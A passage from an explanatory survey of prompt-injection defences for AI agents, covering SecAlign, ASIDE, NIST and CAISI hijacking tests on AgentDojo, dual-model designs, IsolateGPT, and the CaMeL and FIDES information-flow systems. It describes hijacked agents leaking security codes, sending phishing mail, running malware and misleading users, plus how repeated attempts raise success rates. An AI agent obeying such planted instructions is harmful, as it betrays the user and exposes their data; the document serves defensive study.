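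They also tried to compare SecAlign with the instruction hierarchy by testing GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that reportedly uses it. One simple attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 1% of cases. They could not run their strongest attacks, which need access to the model's internals, so this figure is weak evidence of how it would do against a determined attacker.

SecAlign's results were a large improvement, even against attacks quite unlike those in its training. But *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reported attacks, designed around the structure of the models, that broke defences based on fine-tuning. SecAlign's tests were also much simpler than the office assistant's work. Each test was a single request with a short piece of data, and the attacker wanted the model to print one word. An assistant that reads several files and sends email gives an attacker many more chances and much more valuable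 targets.

### Measuring separation without an attacker

Zverev and colleagues set attacks aside and asked how well a model separates instructions from data in the first place. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then add a probe *x*, a short extra request, to one input or the other. The separation score is the average, over many cases, of

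*D*(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*)),

where *D* measures how different two sets of likely outputs are. A model with good separation should carry out the probe when it is among the instructions and merely process it when it is in the data, so the outputs should differ a lot. If a model just joins its two inputs together, it sees the same text in both cases and scores zero.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs and companies often keep the probabilities secret. So Zverev and colleagues look for a "witness", a word that will almost certainly appear if the model carries out the probe and almost certainly won't otherwise. In one case, the task is to judge whether a comment about a product launch is positive or negative, the probe asks for the name of a group of crows, and the witness is "murder".

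The practical score covers only the probes whose witness appears when they are among the instructions. It is the share of those probes whose witness does not appear when they are in the data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are among the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Its utility score is 80%, the share of all probes it answers when they are among the instructions.

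Zverev and colleagues built a set of 9,160 such cases, and none of the models they tested achieved high separation. They also tried better prompts, automatic searches for better prompts, and fine-tuning, but these either failed to improve separation much or made the models less useful.

This test is harder than it may appear because a model fails if it answers the planted question, even if it also does its task. Phi-3 and one of the Llama models judged the comment correctly but then answered the question about crows too. Hines and colleagues would not have counted that as a successful attack, since the planted text did not take over the whole reply. An extra sentence may not matter in a summary, but an office assistant that sends Bob the right document and then deletes a file has done serious damage.

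### ASIDE: building the separation into the model

Wallace and colleagues had suggested that changing the model's structure might help it tell ranks apart. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried such a change in *ASIDE*. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Normally a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the model has to work out from context whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data.

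ASIDE gives each word two embeddings. Words in the instructions keep the usual one. For words in the data, the software splits the embedding's numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The rotation preserves the relationships between data words and gives the model nothing extra to store. The surrounding software decides which text counts as data, so nothing written in a document can change its status. Developers can add the rotation to an existing model and then fine-tune it on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

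Zverev and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They compared the ASIDE version of each model with one that had the same fine-tuning and conventional markers but no rotation. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Utility hardly changed, except that Mistral 7B did worse on one of the two measures. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a public set of injections in text, and from 15.3% to 8.8% on a set of injections in computer code. On two sets of attacks like those in *StruQ*, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

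These reductions are smaller than SecAlign's, but ASIDE involved no training against attacks, and a developer could presumably combine the two. ASIDE comes closest to the separate inputs that Willison had hoped for in 2022. With it, every word of the meeting notes would reach the office assistant reliably marked as data. Attacks still worked in more than a quarter of cases on both of the harder sets.

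### Why the protection is statistical

Software can guarantee the label on a piece of text, but not how the model will respond to it. A language model processes instructions and data through the same mechanism, and training only changes how likely it is to act on each. A filter uses a classifier to decide what counts as an instruction, but the classifier is also a trained model and can also be wrong.

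Willison's objection to a 99% filter therefore also applies to trained models, even when they fail far less often. Two of 23,400 injection attempts against Jatmo succeeded, a rate of about 0.009%. If that rate held, an attacker who got one injection in front of each of a million users would expect to succeed about 85 times.

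## Early 2025: NIST measures agent hijacking and advises designers to assume injection

StruQ and SecAlign had not been tested on agents with tools. On January 17, 2025, NIST's US AI Safety Institute published tests of such agents, measuring how easily an attacker could hijack them. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so the results now appear as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Two months after publishing the tests, NIST suggested in the 2025 edition of its guidance that designers plan for injections to succeed.

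### AgentDojo

The institute used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates four settings in which someone might use an agent and supplies 74 tools for reading and changing the data in them. It includes 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker's goal |
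|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments | Send the user's security code to the attacker |
| Slack (messages between colleagues) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
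| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

The software plants each attack where an outsider could realistically have written it, such as in an email or on a web page, and where the agent will find it while doing the user's task. The task can take up to 18 tool calls. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money has moved or the email has been sent. An earlier test environment had used a language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

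Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds. They also report how often the agent completes the user's task correctly while under attack, with no harmful side effects. An attack that only confuses the agent lowers this second figure, which fell by 10 to 25 percentage points for most of the models they tested.

A single generic attack that addressed both the model and the user by name succeeded in 47.7% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. Success also varied a lot with the setting and the goal. Attacks in the Slack setting worked 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker had written much of what the agent read there. One travel goal required two unrelated actions, and the agent never completed both.

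More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even after the injection has taken control. A low attack success rate may therefore come from a model's limited ability, and could rise when a company upgrades to a more capable one.

AgentDojo remains in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo has over 900 test cases, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four settings.

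### From 11% to 81%

The institute tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model had been among the best at resisting hijacking in AgentDojo's own results. It was much more robust than its predecessor against previously known attacks, the strongest of which succeeded in 11% of cases.

The staff then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in the Workspace setting and measured them on other Workspace tasks that they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. CAISI concluded that a real attacker might not need to know much about the system around the model.

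The model was the same in both measurements, so the whole difference came from the attacks. A company that had seen only the 11% might have thought the agent nearly ready to handle its email. The 81% is good evidence that a low score on known attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The figure itself is now mostly of historical interest, because Anthropic has replaced that model several times. CAISI also left the testing of added defences to later work, so the result doesn't show how well a system with divided permissions would have done.

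The institute also thought AgentDojo left out some of the most harmful attacks. It added three kinds: running the attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to people the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three.

For five goals, the institute compared the results one by one:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
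- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the code that protects the user's login
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely between goals. The malicious program was among the more successful attacks, and it could enable many others. Bulk theft of data succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against neglecting it, because one success would do far more harm than a stray email. If one attack does a thousand times as much damage as another, it is the greater risk even if it succeeds 5% of the time and the other succeeds 90% of the time, so an organisation can tell little about its potential losses from an average of the two rates.

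### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed if repeated. AgentDojo normally counts one attempt per case. When the institute made 25 attempts at each of the five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The calculation for 20 edits of the meeting notes generalises easily. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

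1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against someone who can send 100 emails. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. With CAISI's figures of 57% for *p* and 25 for *k*, it gives almost exactly 100%, but the measured rate was 80%, probably because 57% is an average over very different cases. If an attack always worked in half of the cases and never in the other half, the average success rate would be 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a thousand. In the formula, *p* should be the probability for a particular case, which attackers and designers seldom know.

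Real attempts may also depend on one another. An attacker who learns that one wording failed can try another, and may do better than the formula predicts. A company that notices the early failures can block the sender, in which case the attacker will do worse.

### What the 2025 edition advises

Vassilev and colleagues published the 2025 edition in March. One of its authors worked at the US institute and another at the UK institute that had helped with the January tests. The edition's guidance on defending against indirect injection takes up about half a page, in section 3.4.4, and begins with three groups of defences. Under training, it lists models fine-tuned for one task, such as Jatmo, and models trained to rank instructions by source. Under detection, it refers to various detectors, many of which are language models. Under input processing, it lists filtering out instructions that come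 from third parties, spotlighting, and telling the model to ignore instructions in untrusted data.

Vassilev and colleagues then state that current defences do not fully protect against every technique, so designers "may design systems with the assumption that prompt injection attacks are possible" if a model reads untrusted input. Their two examples are using several language models with different permissions and letting models deal with untrustworthy data sources "only through well-defined interfaces".

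The word "may" is weak. In technical standards, "may" usually permits, "should" recommends and "shall" requires. The 2025 edition is a voluntary survey of the field, so NIST had little reason to write "shall", but it could have written "should", and the January results would have supported it. Because the edition says only "may", a designer who relies entirely on a filter has not gone against NIST's advice.

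Two other passages in the edition apply the same idea to different threats. Section 3.2.3 covers supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a model or its training data before the designer gets it, and suggests treating models as untrusted components. Section 3.3.3 covers hostile users and suggests designing a system on the assumption that the model "can and will produce malicious output" if such users can reach it. The model may then leak any sensitive data it can access or take any harmful action it is able to take.

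"Can and will" is stronger than "possible", and it leads to a different design. Designers who expect the model to turn malicious have to consider what it could do then and take away whatever would be intolerable, whereas those who think an injection is merely possible might add a good filter and accept what gets past it. Vassilev and colleagues give some theoretical support for the stronger wording in their closing discussion. They cite a finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will make it do so. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would then leave the model open to attack. The finding does not establish how hard that prompt is to find, and Vassilev and colleagues still see value in testing because it can make an attack too difficult for many attackers.

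The three threats also call for somewhat different precautions. When the user is hostile, a designer can prevent much of the harm by giving the model access only to what that user is already allowed to see and do. That does little against a hostile document, because the agent needs the user's files and email account to be useful, and those are what the attacker is after. If somebody has tampered with the model itself, dividing the work between two copies may not help, because the copy with the permissions could be compromised too.

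### Several models with different permissions

Vassilev and colleagues cite two blog posts for their first example. One is *Prompt injection defenses should suck less* (March 2024) by Kai Greshake, the first author of the research that introduced indirect prompt injection. The other is Willison's 2023 post on the dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model uses the tools and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. Willison had offered this as an untested theory, and the post NIST cited gave no success rate for it.

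AgentDojo does test a simpler, related defense, which Debenedetti and colleagues call a tool filter. Before GPT-4o reads any untrusted data, it picks the tools it will need based on the user's request, and it can use only those from then on. If the user wants a summary of some emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading email and loses the one for sending it. This still uses only one model, but it removes permissions before an attacker has any influence.

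The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5% of test cases. A separate detector did almost as well, at 8%, but it flagged so many harmless tool results that the agent completed far fewer of its legitimate tasks. The filter worked because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only require reading, whereas the attacker usually wants the agent to send or change something.

In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools required for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The same is true of the office assistant. To send Bob his document, it needs to search for files, open them and send email. A tool filter would stop it from deleting files, but a stranger who had edited the meeting notes could still make it email other documents to an outside address.

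The filter also fails if the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need. Suppose the user asks it to do whatever Bob requested in the notes. The agent has to read the notes to find out whether Bob wants a document, a meeting or a payment, and by then the stranger's text may influence its choice of tools. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a weakness that AgentDojo did not test. If an agent handles many tasks in the same conversation, an injection could tell it to wait until a later task gives it the tools the attack needs.

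They expected that such cases would need stronger isolation, as in Willison's design, where the planning model never sees the content and separate models read it. But they noted that an attacker could still corrupt a result. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, one hotel's listing could contain an injection that makes the reading model always choose that hotel. The planner would then pass on the attacker's choice without being hijacked itself, much as a dual LLM assistant would send Bob's document to a false address.

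### Well-defined interfaces

For interfaces, Vassilev and colleagues cite SecGPT, which its designers later renamed IsolateGPT. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with assistants that let users install apps from other companies. Each app consists mainly of a description in ordinary language and a set of functions that the model can call. Normally the descriptions and results of all the apps go into the same sequence of text, so a malicious app can interfere with the others. Wu and colleagues compared this to early web browsers, which ran code from different websites without enough separation.

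IsolateGPT gives each app its own language model and its own memory, and runs it in a separate process. A central component, the hub, deals with the user and the apps. A request goes through it as follows:

1. A planning model in the hub reads the user's request and the apps' descriptions. It chooses a main app and any others that the main app may need.
2. The hub starts the main app and passes on the request, with whatever stored information the user agrees to share.
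3. If the main app needs something from another app, it asks the hub for that function. The hub replies with the format that the request and the answer must have.
4. Ordinary software, with no AI in it, carries the messages through the hub and drops any that do not fit the format.
5. The user approves exchanges of free text, and also any action that can't be undone, such as sending an email or buying something.

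The defined interface is the format of the messages. Software can automatically check that a message is a date or a whole number, and neither leaves much room for an instruction. It can't check free text this way, so IsolateGPT asks the user to decide. To help, the hub compares the exchange with the plan it made before any app ran, and warns the user if the exchange wasn't in it. Users can also give two apps lasting permission to work together, but they must still approve actions that can't be undone.

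Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, using GPT-4, against 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to take over another or steal data from it or the system. Against a version they built without the isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, each with a warning. The rest failed without the user having to do anything.

In a separate demonstration, the assistant received an email with injected instructions to take sensitive documents from the user's online storage. The version without isolation sent the documents to the attacker and deleted the evidence. In IsolateGPT, the hijacked email app first had to request access to the storage app, and the attack failed. IsolateGPT did as well as the version without isolation on a set of legitimate tasks, and about three-quarters of requests took less than 30% longer.

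These results are encouraging, but the 7.6% counts warnings, not successful attacks. The attack success rate would be zero if users heeded every warning, and might be as high as 7.6% if they clicked through them all, as Willison had feared. Users should be less likely to ignore a warning that appears only when something unexpected happens than one that appears for every action, though IsolateGPT also shows many routine warnings.

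Wu and colleagues also left out attacks that stay within a single app. An email app has to read emails, and one of them can hijack its model. IsolateGPT is meant to stop the damage from spreading to other apps, not to protect the email app itself. This fits NIST's wording rather poorly. The 2025 edition has models reach untrustworthy data only through a defined interface, whereas in IsolateGPT each app's model reads that data directly and the interface sits between apps.

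Suppose the office assistant uses one app for the user's files and another for email. The file app's model reads the meeting notes and also has the tools to change files, so a planted instruction to delete something would reach a model that could carry it out. The main protection left would be the user refusing to approve the deletion. In a dual LLM design, the model that reads the notes has no tools for changing files.

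The false address would pass IsolateGPT's format check and probably wouldn't set off a warning, because the hub's plan already had the two apps working together. The user would have to spot the wrong address before approving the email.

### What NIST leaves to the designer

The 2025 edition does not define which sources are untrusted, and the works it cites disagree. Willison's privileged model accepts input from trusted sources, mainly the user. Wu and colleagues distrust the apps and everything the apps read, but assume someone has already checked the apps' descriptions and message formats. NIST's section on direct attacks treats the user as a possible attacker. A company that builds an assistant for its staff has to decide whether to trust a colleague's email, and how to treat a file that the user started and five other people have since edited. Trusting too much exposes the assistant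 to attacks, but if it trusts only the user's own words, it may be unable to read the notes it needs.

Permissions, too, can be split in different ways. The dual LLM pattern divides them by what a model reads, and IsolateGPT by which app a model serves. Both count as "multiple LLMs with different permissions", but they stop different attacks. A designer also has to decide how narrow each permission should be. Permission to send email to anyone is much more dangerous than permission to reply to people in the user's address book. Willison considered letting software approve low-risk actions automatically and asking the user about the rest. The idea made him nervous because attackers look for the unusual cases that such a scheme would misjudge.

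The edition gives no test of when an interface is defined well enough. A number or a choice from a short list is fairly safe and free text is not, but a lot of useful data falls in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that software may be able to check web addresses without involving the user. But an address can have the right format and still carry stolen data, so Willison would let an assistant produce links only to approved sites.

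The edition also doesn't explain how to test whether a finished design works. It mentions AgentDojo as a way to measure how vulnerable agents are, and says elsewhere that researchers' results are often impossible to compare because their assumptions and methods differ. That is true of the two sets of tests here. CAISI counted successful hijackings of one model, while Wu and colleagues counted warnings in a system with several models, so the figures don't show how IsolateGPT would have fared against the attacks that reached 81%. Those attacks were also written to persuade a model. An attacker facing a split design would look for free text that passes between the parts, or for a tool with more permission than it needs, and a fair test would need people looking for those weaknesses.

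## 2025: software that tracks where data came from and checks each action

In the dual LLM pattern, a stranger who edits the meeting notes cannot choose which tools the assistant calls, but can still supply the address it sends Bob's document to. In March 2025, Google DeepMind proposed a fix in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues. Their system, CaMeL, records where each value came from and checks that record before every tool call. Two months later, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, described a related system called FIDES.

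Both systems attach provenance labels to data, which are tags kept by ordinary software that record where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Computer scientists call this method information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning published the mathematics behind it in 1976. The method suits agents because the labels are stored outside the model, so an attacker cannot change them by writing something persuasive in a document.

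### A program written before any data is read

CaMeL handles a request in four stages:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. It never reads untrusted text.
2. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model. The call specifies a type for the answer, such as an email address or a date.
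3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers, and carries the labels forward when the program computes one value from another.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that looks at the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and allows or denies the call. After a denial, the system can stop or ask the user to approve the action.

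For the request about Bob, the privileged model might write this:

```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
title    = ask_quarantined("Title of the document Bob wants", notes, Text)
document = open_file(title)
send_email(address, "Here is the document you asked for.", document)
```

As in Willison's design, a stranger who edits the notes cannot change the plan. CaMeL adds a way for the interpreter to track the address from the notes to the email.

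Writing the program in advance makes some tasks harder. The program can contain branches and loops, but the model has to write every branch without seeing the data. It also needs the format of each tool's results, which AgentDojo's tool descriptions leave out because an ordinary agent can work it out from the results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that both its own evaluation and the original one had to add this information. It describes this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

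Willison noted that the division also helps protect privacy. The company that runs the privileged model sees the user's request but none of the user's files. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be a smaller one running on the user's own computer.

### The decision to send Bob's document

Suppose the user, Bob and the stranger can all open the meeting notes, but only the user and Bob can open the document Bob wants. When the program reaches its last line, the labels are as follows.

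| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The notes | A file that the stranger can edit | The user, Bob and the stranger |
| The address | The notes, through the quarantined model | The user, Bob and the stranger |
| The title | The notes, through the quarantined model | The user, Bob and the stranger |
| The document | The user's files, and the notes through the title | The user and Bob |
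| The covering message | The program, which the model wrote from the user's request | Anyone |

Searching and reading change nothing, so their policies can always allow them, but sending an email needs a check. The policy Willison uses to explain CaMeL allows an email only if the recipient's address is trusted. An address the user typed would pass. This one came from the notes, so the interpreter holds the email back, and the system can show the user the address and ask them to approve it. The user could also set the policy to accept certain known addresses without asking.

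This policy treats Bob's real address and the stranger's false one the same because both came from the same file. A label records only where a value came from, and a value from an untrusted source may be correct. The system therefore asks the user about the address in both cases, and the document is safe only if the user notices when the address is wrong.

A policy based on readers can do better here. It allows an email if every recipient may already read everything in it. Bob may read the document, so the email to his real address goes out without a question. The interpreter stops the email to the false address because the stranger may not read the document. But if the user wants to give Bob a document he cannot yet open, the policy will stop the genuine email too.

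The readers policy also helps if the stranger changes the title, because the interpreter won't send Bob a confidential salary file he has no right to read. But it will still send him a wrong document that he is allowed to read. The labels are good at preventing leaks but do much less to prevent false content, so if the program has the quarantined model write part of the covering message, a false deadline in the notes can still reach Bob.

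CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, when the program reaches it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out two drawbacks. A long task may fail at its last step, after the system has run all the others. And a policy for a single call cannot naturally express a rule about the whole job, such as that someone must close every ticket the agent opens. The researchers' extension turns the program into a formal model and checks such rules before any tool runs. It caught all seven of the unsafe programs they had constructed, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often it matters.

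### How FIDES combines labels

In FIDES, the main model (the planner) chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent. This is more flexible than following a program written in advance, but it could let untrusted results reach the planner.

Every label in FIDES has two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part lists the people who may read the data, or in a simpler version just marks it as public or secret. When software or a model derives a new value from two others, the new value takes the combined restrictions of both:

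L(*f*(*x*, *y*)) = L(*x*) ⊔ L(*y*).

L(*x*) is the label of *x*, and the symbol ⊔, called a join, gives the mildest label that is at least as strict as both. A result is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result. When the assistant uses a title from the notes to open a file, for example, the document's label is

(U, {user, Bob, stranger}) ⊔ (T, {user, Bob}) = (U, {user, Bob}).

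The same rule covers the planner. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a long text influenced a model's output, so FIDES treats all of it as an influence and gives the planner's whole conversation its own label. If one untrusted email enters the conversation, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every action the planner chooses afterwards.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If a tool's result has a stricter label than the conversation, the software stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the planner may see the trusted date of an email while the untrusted body stays hidden. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents and store the answer in a new variable.

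It can also open the variable and read the contents, which CaMeL's privileged model never can. Doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and the policies then block consequential actions such as payments. This doesn't affect an assistant that only has to answer the user's question, but one that has to read a letter and then pay a bill may be unable to finish.

### Restricted answers as a defined interface

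If the user asks the assistant to do whatever Bob requested in the notes, the planner needs information from untrusted text before it can choose an action. If the quarantined model supplies that information as free text, its answer could include an instruction from a stranger.

Costa and colleagues let the planner restrict the type of the quarantined model's answer. As the model generates the answer, software rules out any token that would not fit the type, a technique called constrained decoding. The type then becomes part of the answer's label. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries at most one bit, a choice from a list of *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text.

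For Bob's request, the options could be "send a document", "arrange a meeting" and "neither". The planner would read the choice, while details such as the title or date would stay in variables.

Willison had allowed fixed categories like these in 2023. FIDES builds the idea into its labels, so designers can judge the "well-defined interfaces" in NIST's 2025 edition by how much information can pass through them.

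Even a small amount of information can do harm, though, since a single "yes" could release a large payment. Software can check the format of an email address, but the address the stranger wants to substitute would pass that check too. Restricting the type protects the planner from new instructions, but the policy still has to protect the user from a bad value. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so their results don't measure how well it works.

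### Why the choice of policy matters

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and the values it uses are trusted. The confidentiality policy lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

A designer can combine the two policies in several ways. Requiring an action to satisfy both is safest but blocks the most legitimate work. Using only the confidentiality policy does not stop hijacking, but it limits what a hijacked agent can leak. Requiring an action to satisfy at least one is a compromise. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents that reuses these policies, explains that data can then go to someone who was not allowed to read it, but only if no attacker influenced the decision. This is useful because people often want to share a file with someone new.

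For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues used the compromise for sending email and simplified the integrity policy to check only the decision to call the tool, not where the values came from. Under those rules, the assistant would send Bob's document to the stranger. The decision to send an email counts as trusted because the planner made it at the user's request and never read the notes. The false address is untrusted, but the policy doesn't check it.

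The same paper describes a stricter rule that requires the recipient to be trusted too. This rule would block the false address, but it would allow Bob's real one only if he could already read the document. FIDES can enforce either rule with the same labels, so whether a company that installs it is protected against this attack depends on which rule the company uses.

### What the systems guarantee

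CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the program the privileged model wrote, and that a tool runs only if its policy allows the call. FIDES makes only the guarantee about tool calls. Its planner can read untrusted text, but doing so restricts what the planner can do afterward.

FIDES can also enforce explicit secrecy. If two versions of the user's data differ only in their secrets, running the same series of tool calls on each must produce results that look the same to an outsider. The agent therefore cannot copy a secret into a place where the outsider can see it. Explicit secrecy does not cover what an outsider might infer from which tools the agent chose to call. Costa and colleagues thought that preventing this too would make agents nearly useless.

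Within their limits, these guarantees hold for every possible wording of an attack, including those that nobody has thought of. No filter or trained model can offer that. But the guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy, with no hostile text pasted into it.
- The system prompt, the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up to FIDES from Microsoft, state that attacks hidden in a tool's description are out of scope for both systems.
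- The labels are correct. An email that the software wrongly marks as trusted gets past the integrity checks.
- The policies forbid what the organisation wants to prevent.
- The software that runs the program and tracks the labels works properly.

The last assumption is hard to confirm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is an awkward choice because a value's type can change while a program runs and an error can send the program down another path. Both make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. CaMeL's restrictions on Python presumably help, but they don't provide that proof.

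The guarantees do not cover ordinary mistakes. A planner that misunderstands the user can send the wrong file, and the policies may allow it. The guarantees also do not ensure that the quarantined model's answers are true. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the model produce an empty summary of the user's inbox. The summary would at least have an untrusted label, which the software could show to the user.

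### Attacks on AgentDojo

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reprints CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, in which no attacks succeeded. In the paper's own test of GPT-4o with no defence, attacks succeeded in 57.7% of test cases.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, also with GPT-4o, against a standard AgentDojo attack that assumes the attacker knows the names of the tools. Against an ordinary agent, 152 of the attacks succeeded. Against FIDES with its policies switched off, 21 succeeded, because nothing then stopped the planner from opening untrusted variables and acting on them. That was no better than AgentDojo's tool filter, which let 20 succeed. With the policies on, no attacks succeeded against FIDES.

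AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes, which the researchers excluded after checking by hand. Across the systems they tested, they excluded attacks that the policy had blocked but AgentDojo had scored as successful, actions that the policy deliberately allowed because they leaked nothing, and attacks that changed only the wording of an answer. One attack of the last kind tries to make the agent tell the user that a certain place is well worth visiting. The exclusions are fair in a test of whether the agent took a forbidden action, but the altered answer might still mislead the user.

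The labels in the test were also better than a company could expect to have. AgentDojo doesn't label which data is trustworthy, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The designer of a real system can't know in advance all the places where attackers will write.

A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also scored zero with a simple filter, a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions, and it completed more of the legitimate tasks than CaMeL did. When they designed attacks specifically against the filter, some got through. The design of CaMeL and FIDES is a better reason to trust them, because their protection depends on correct labels and careful policies rather than on how an attack is worded.

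### The cost in completed tasks

The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that an ordinary agent and FIDES completed in Costa and colleagues' tests when nobody was attacking. FIDES had its policies on and could not ask a person for approval. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The last row is an average weighted by the number of tasks in each setting.

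| Setting | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o with FIDES | o1, no defence | o1 with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 59% | 70% | 65% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% | 82% | 68% |
| Banking | 99% | 53% | 96% | 56% |
| Slack | 93% | 48% | 88% | 54% |
| All 97 tasks | 82% | 52% | 81% | 62% |

The loss has two causes. First, the planner has to work with variables it cannot read, and GPT-4o often confused their names or forgot to use the quarantined model. With the policies off, hiding data reduced GPT-4o's overall score from 82% to 61% but o1's only from 81% to 78%, so a more capable model can avoid most of this loss.

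The other cause is the policies themselves, which lowered o1's score from 78% to 62%. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. An attacker could have written the file, so FIDES blocks the payment, as its designers intended. A more capable planner will not help unless it can find another way to do the task.

Adding only labels and policies to an ordinary agent works considerably worse. With this setup, GPT-4o completed about 41% of the tasks because the first untrusted result made the whole conversation untrusted. Hiding data recovers some of that loss.

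CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o are similar to those of FIDES. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give its utility as 53.6%, plus or minus 9.9 points, compared with 83.0% for the undefended agent in their own test. During attacks, CaMeL completed 54.5% of the legitimate tasks and the undefended agent completed 50.0%. Attacks divert an ordinary agent from its task but don't change CaMeL's program.

Other researchers have since run CaMeL's released code and found a range of results:

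| Test | Legitimate tasks that CaMeL completed |
|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), with two models | 18 of 48 (38%) with each model |
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *AgentSys* (2026) | 30% |

The last three papers each promote a rival system, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to its own test setup, so the low figures may partly reflect how well the code was set up. The papers agree about security, however. None of the 629 attacks in the *SecureClaw* test succeeded, and *AgentSys* also reports an attack success rate of zero.

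Nikolaou and colleagues give the clearest account of why CaMeL fails at tasks. In 22 of the 97 tasks, the program didn't do what the user had asked, and they expect better models to reduce that number. In at least 17 others, the policies blocked a program even though there was no attack. FIDES fails in the same two ways, and for both systems, only the first kind of failure is likely to become less common as models improve.

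### The cost in tokens

Companies usually pay for a language model by the token, so extra calls to a quarantined model add expense as well as delay. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that, on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. A few tasks used far more tokens, so the average increase was larger, from 3,764 to 13,463 input tokens per task and from 303 to 1,843 output tokens. In the *AgentSys* comparison, CaMeL used more tokens than any other defence.

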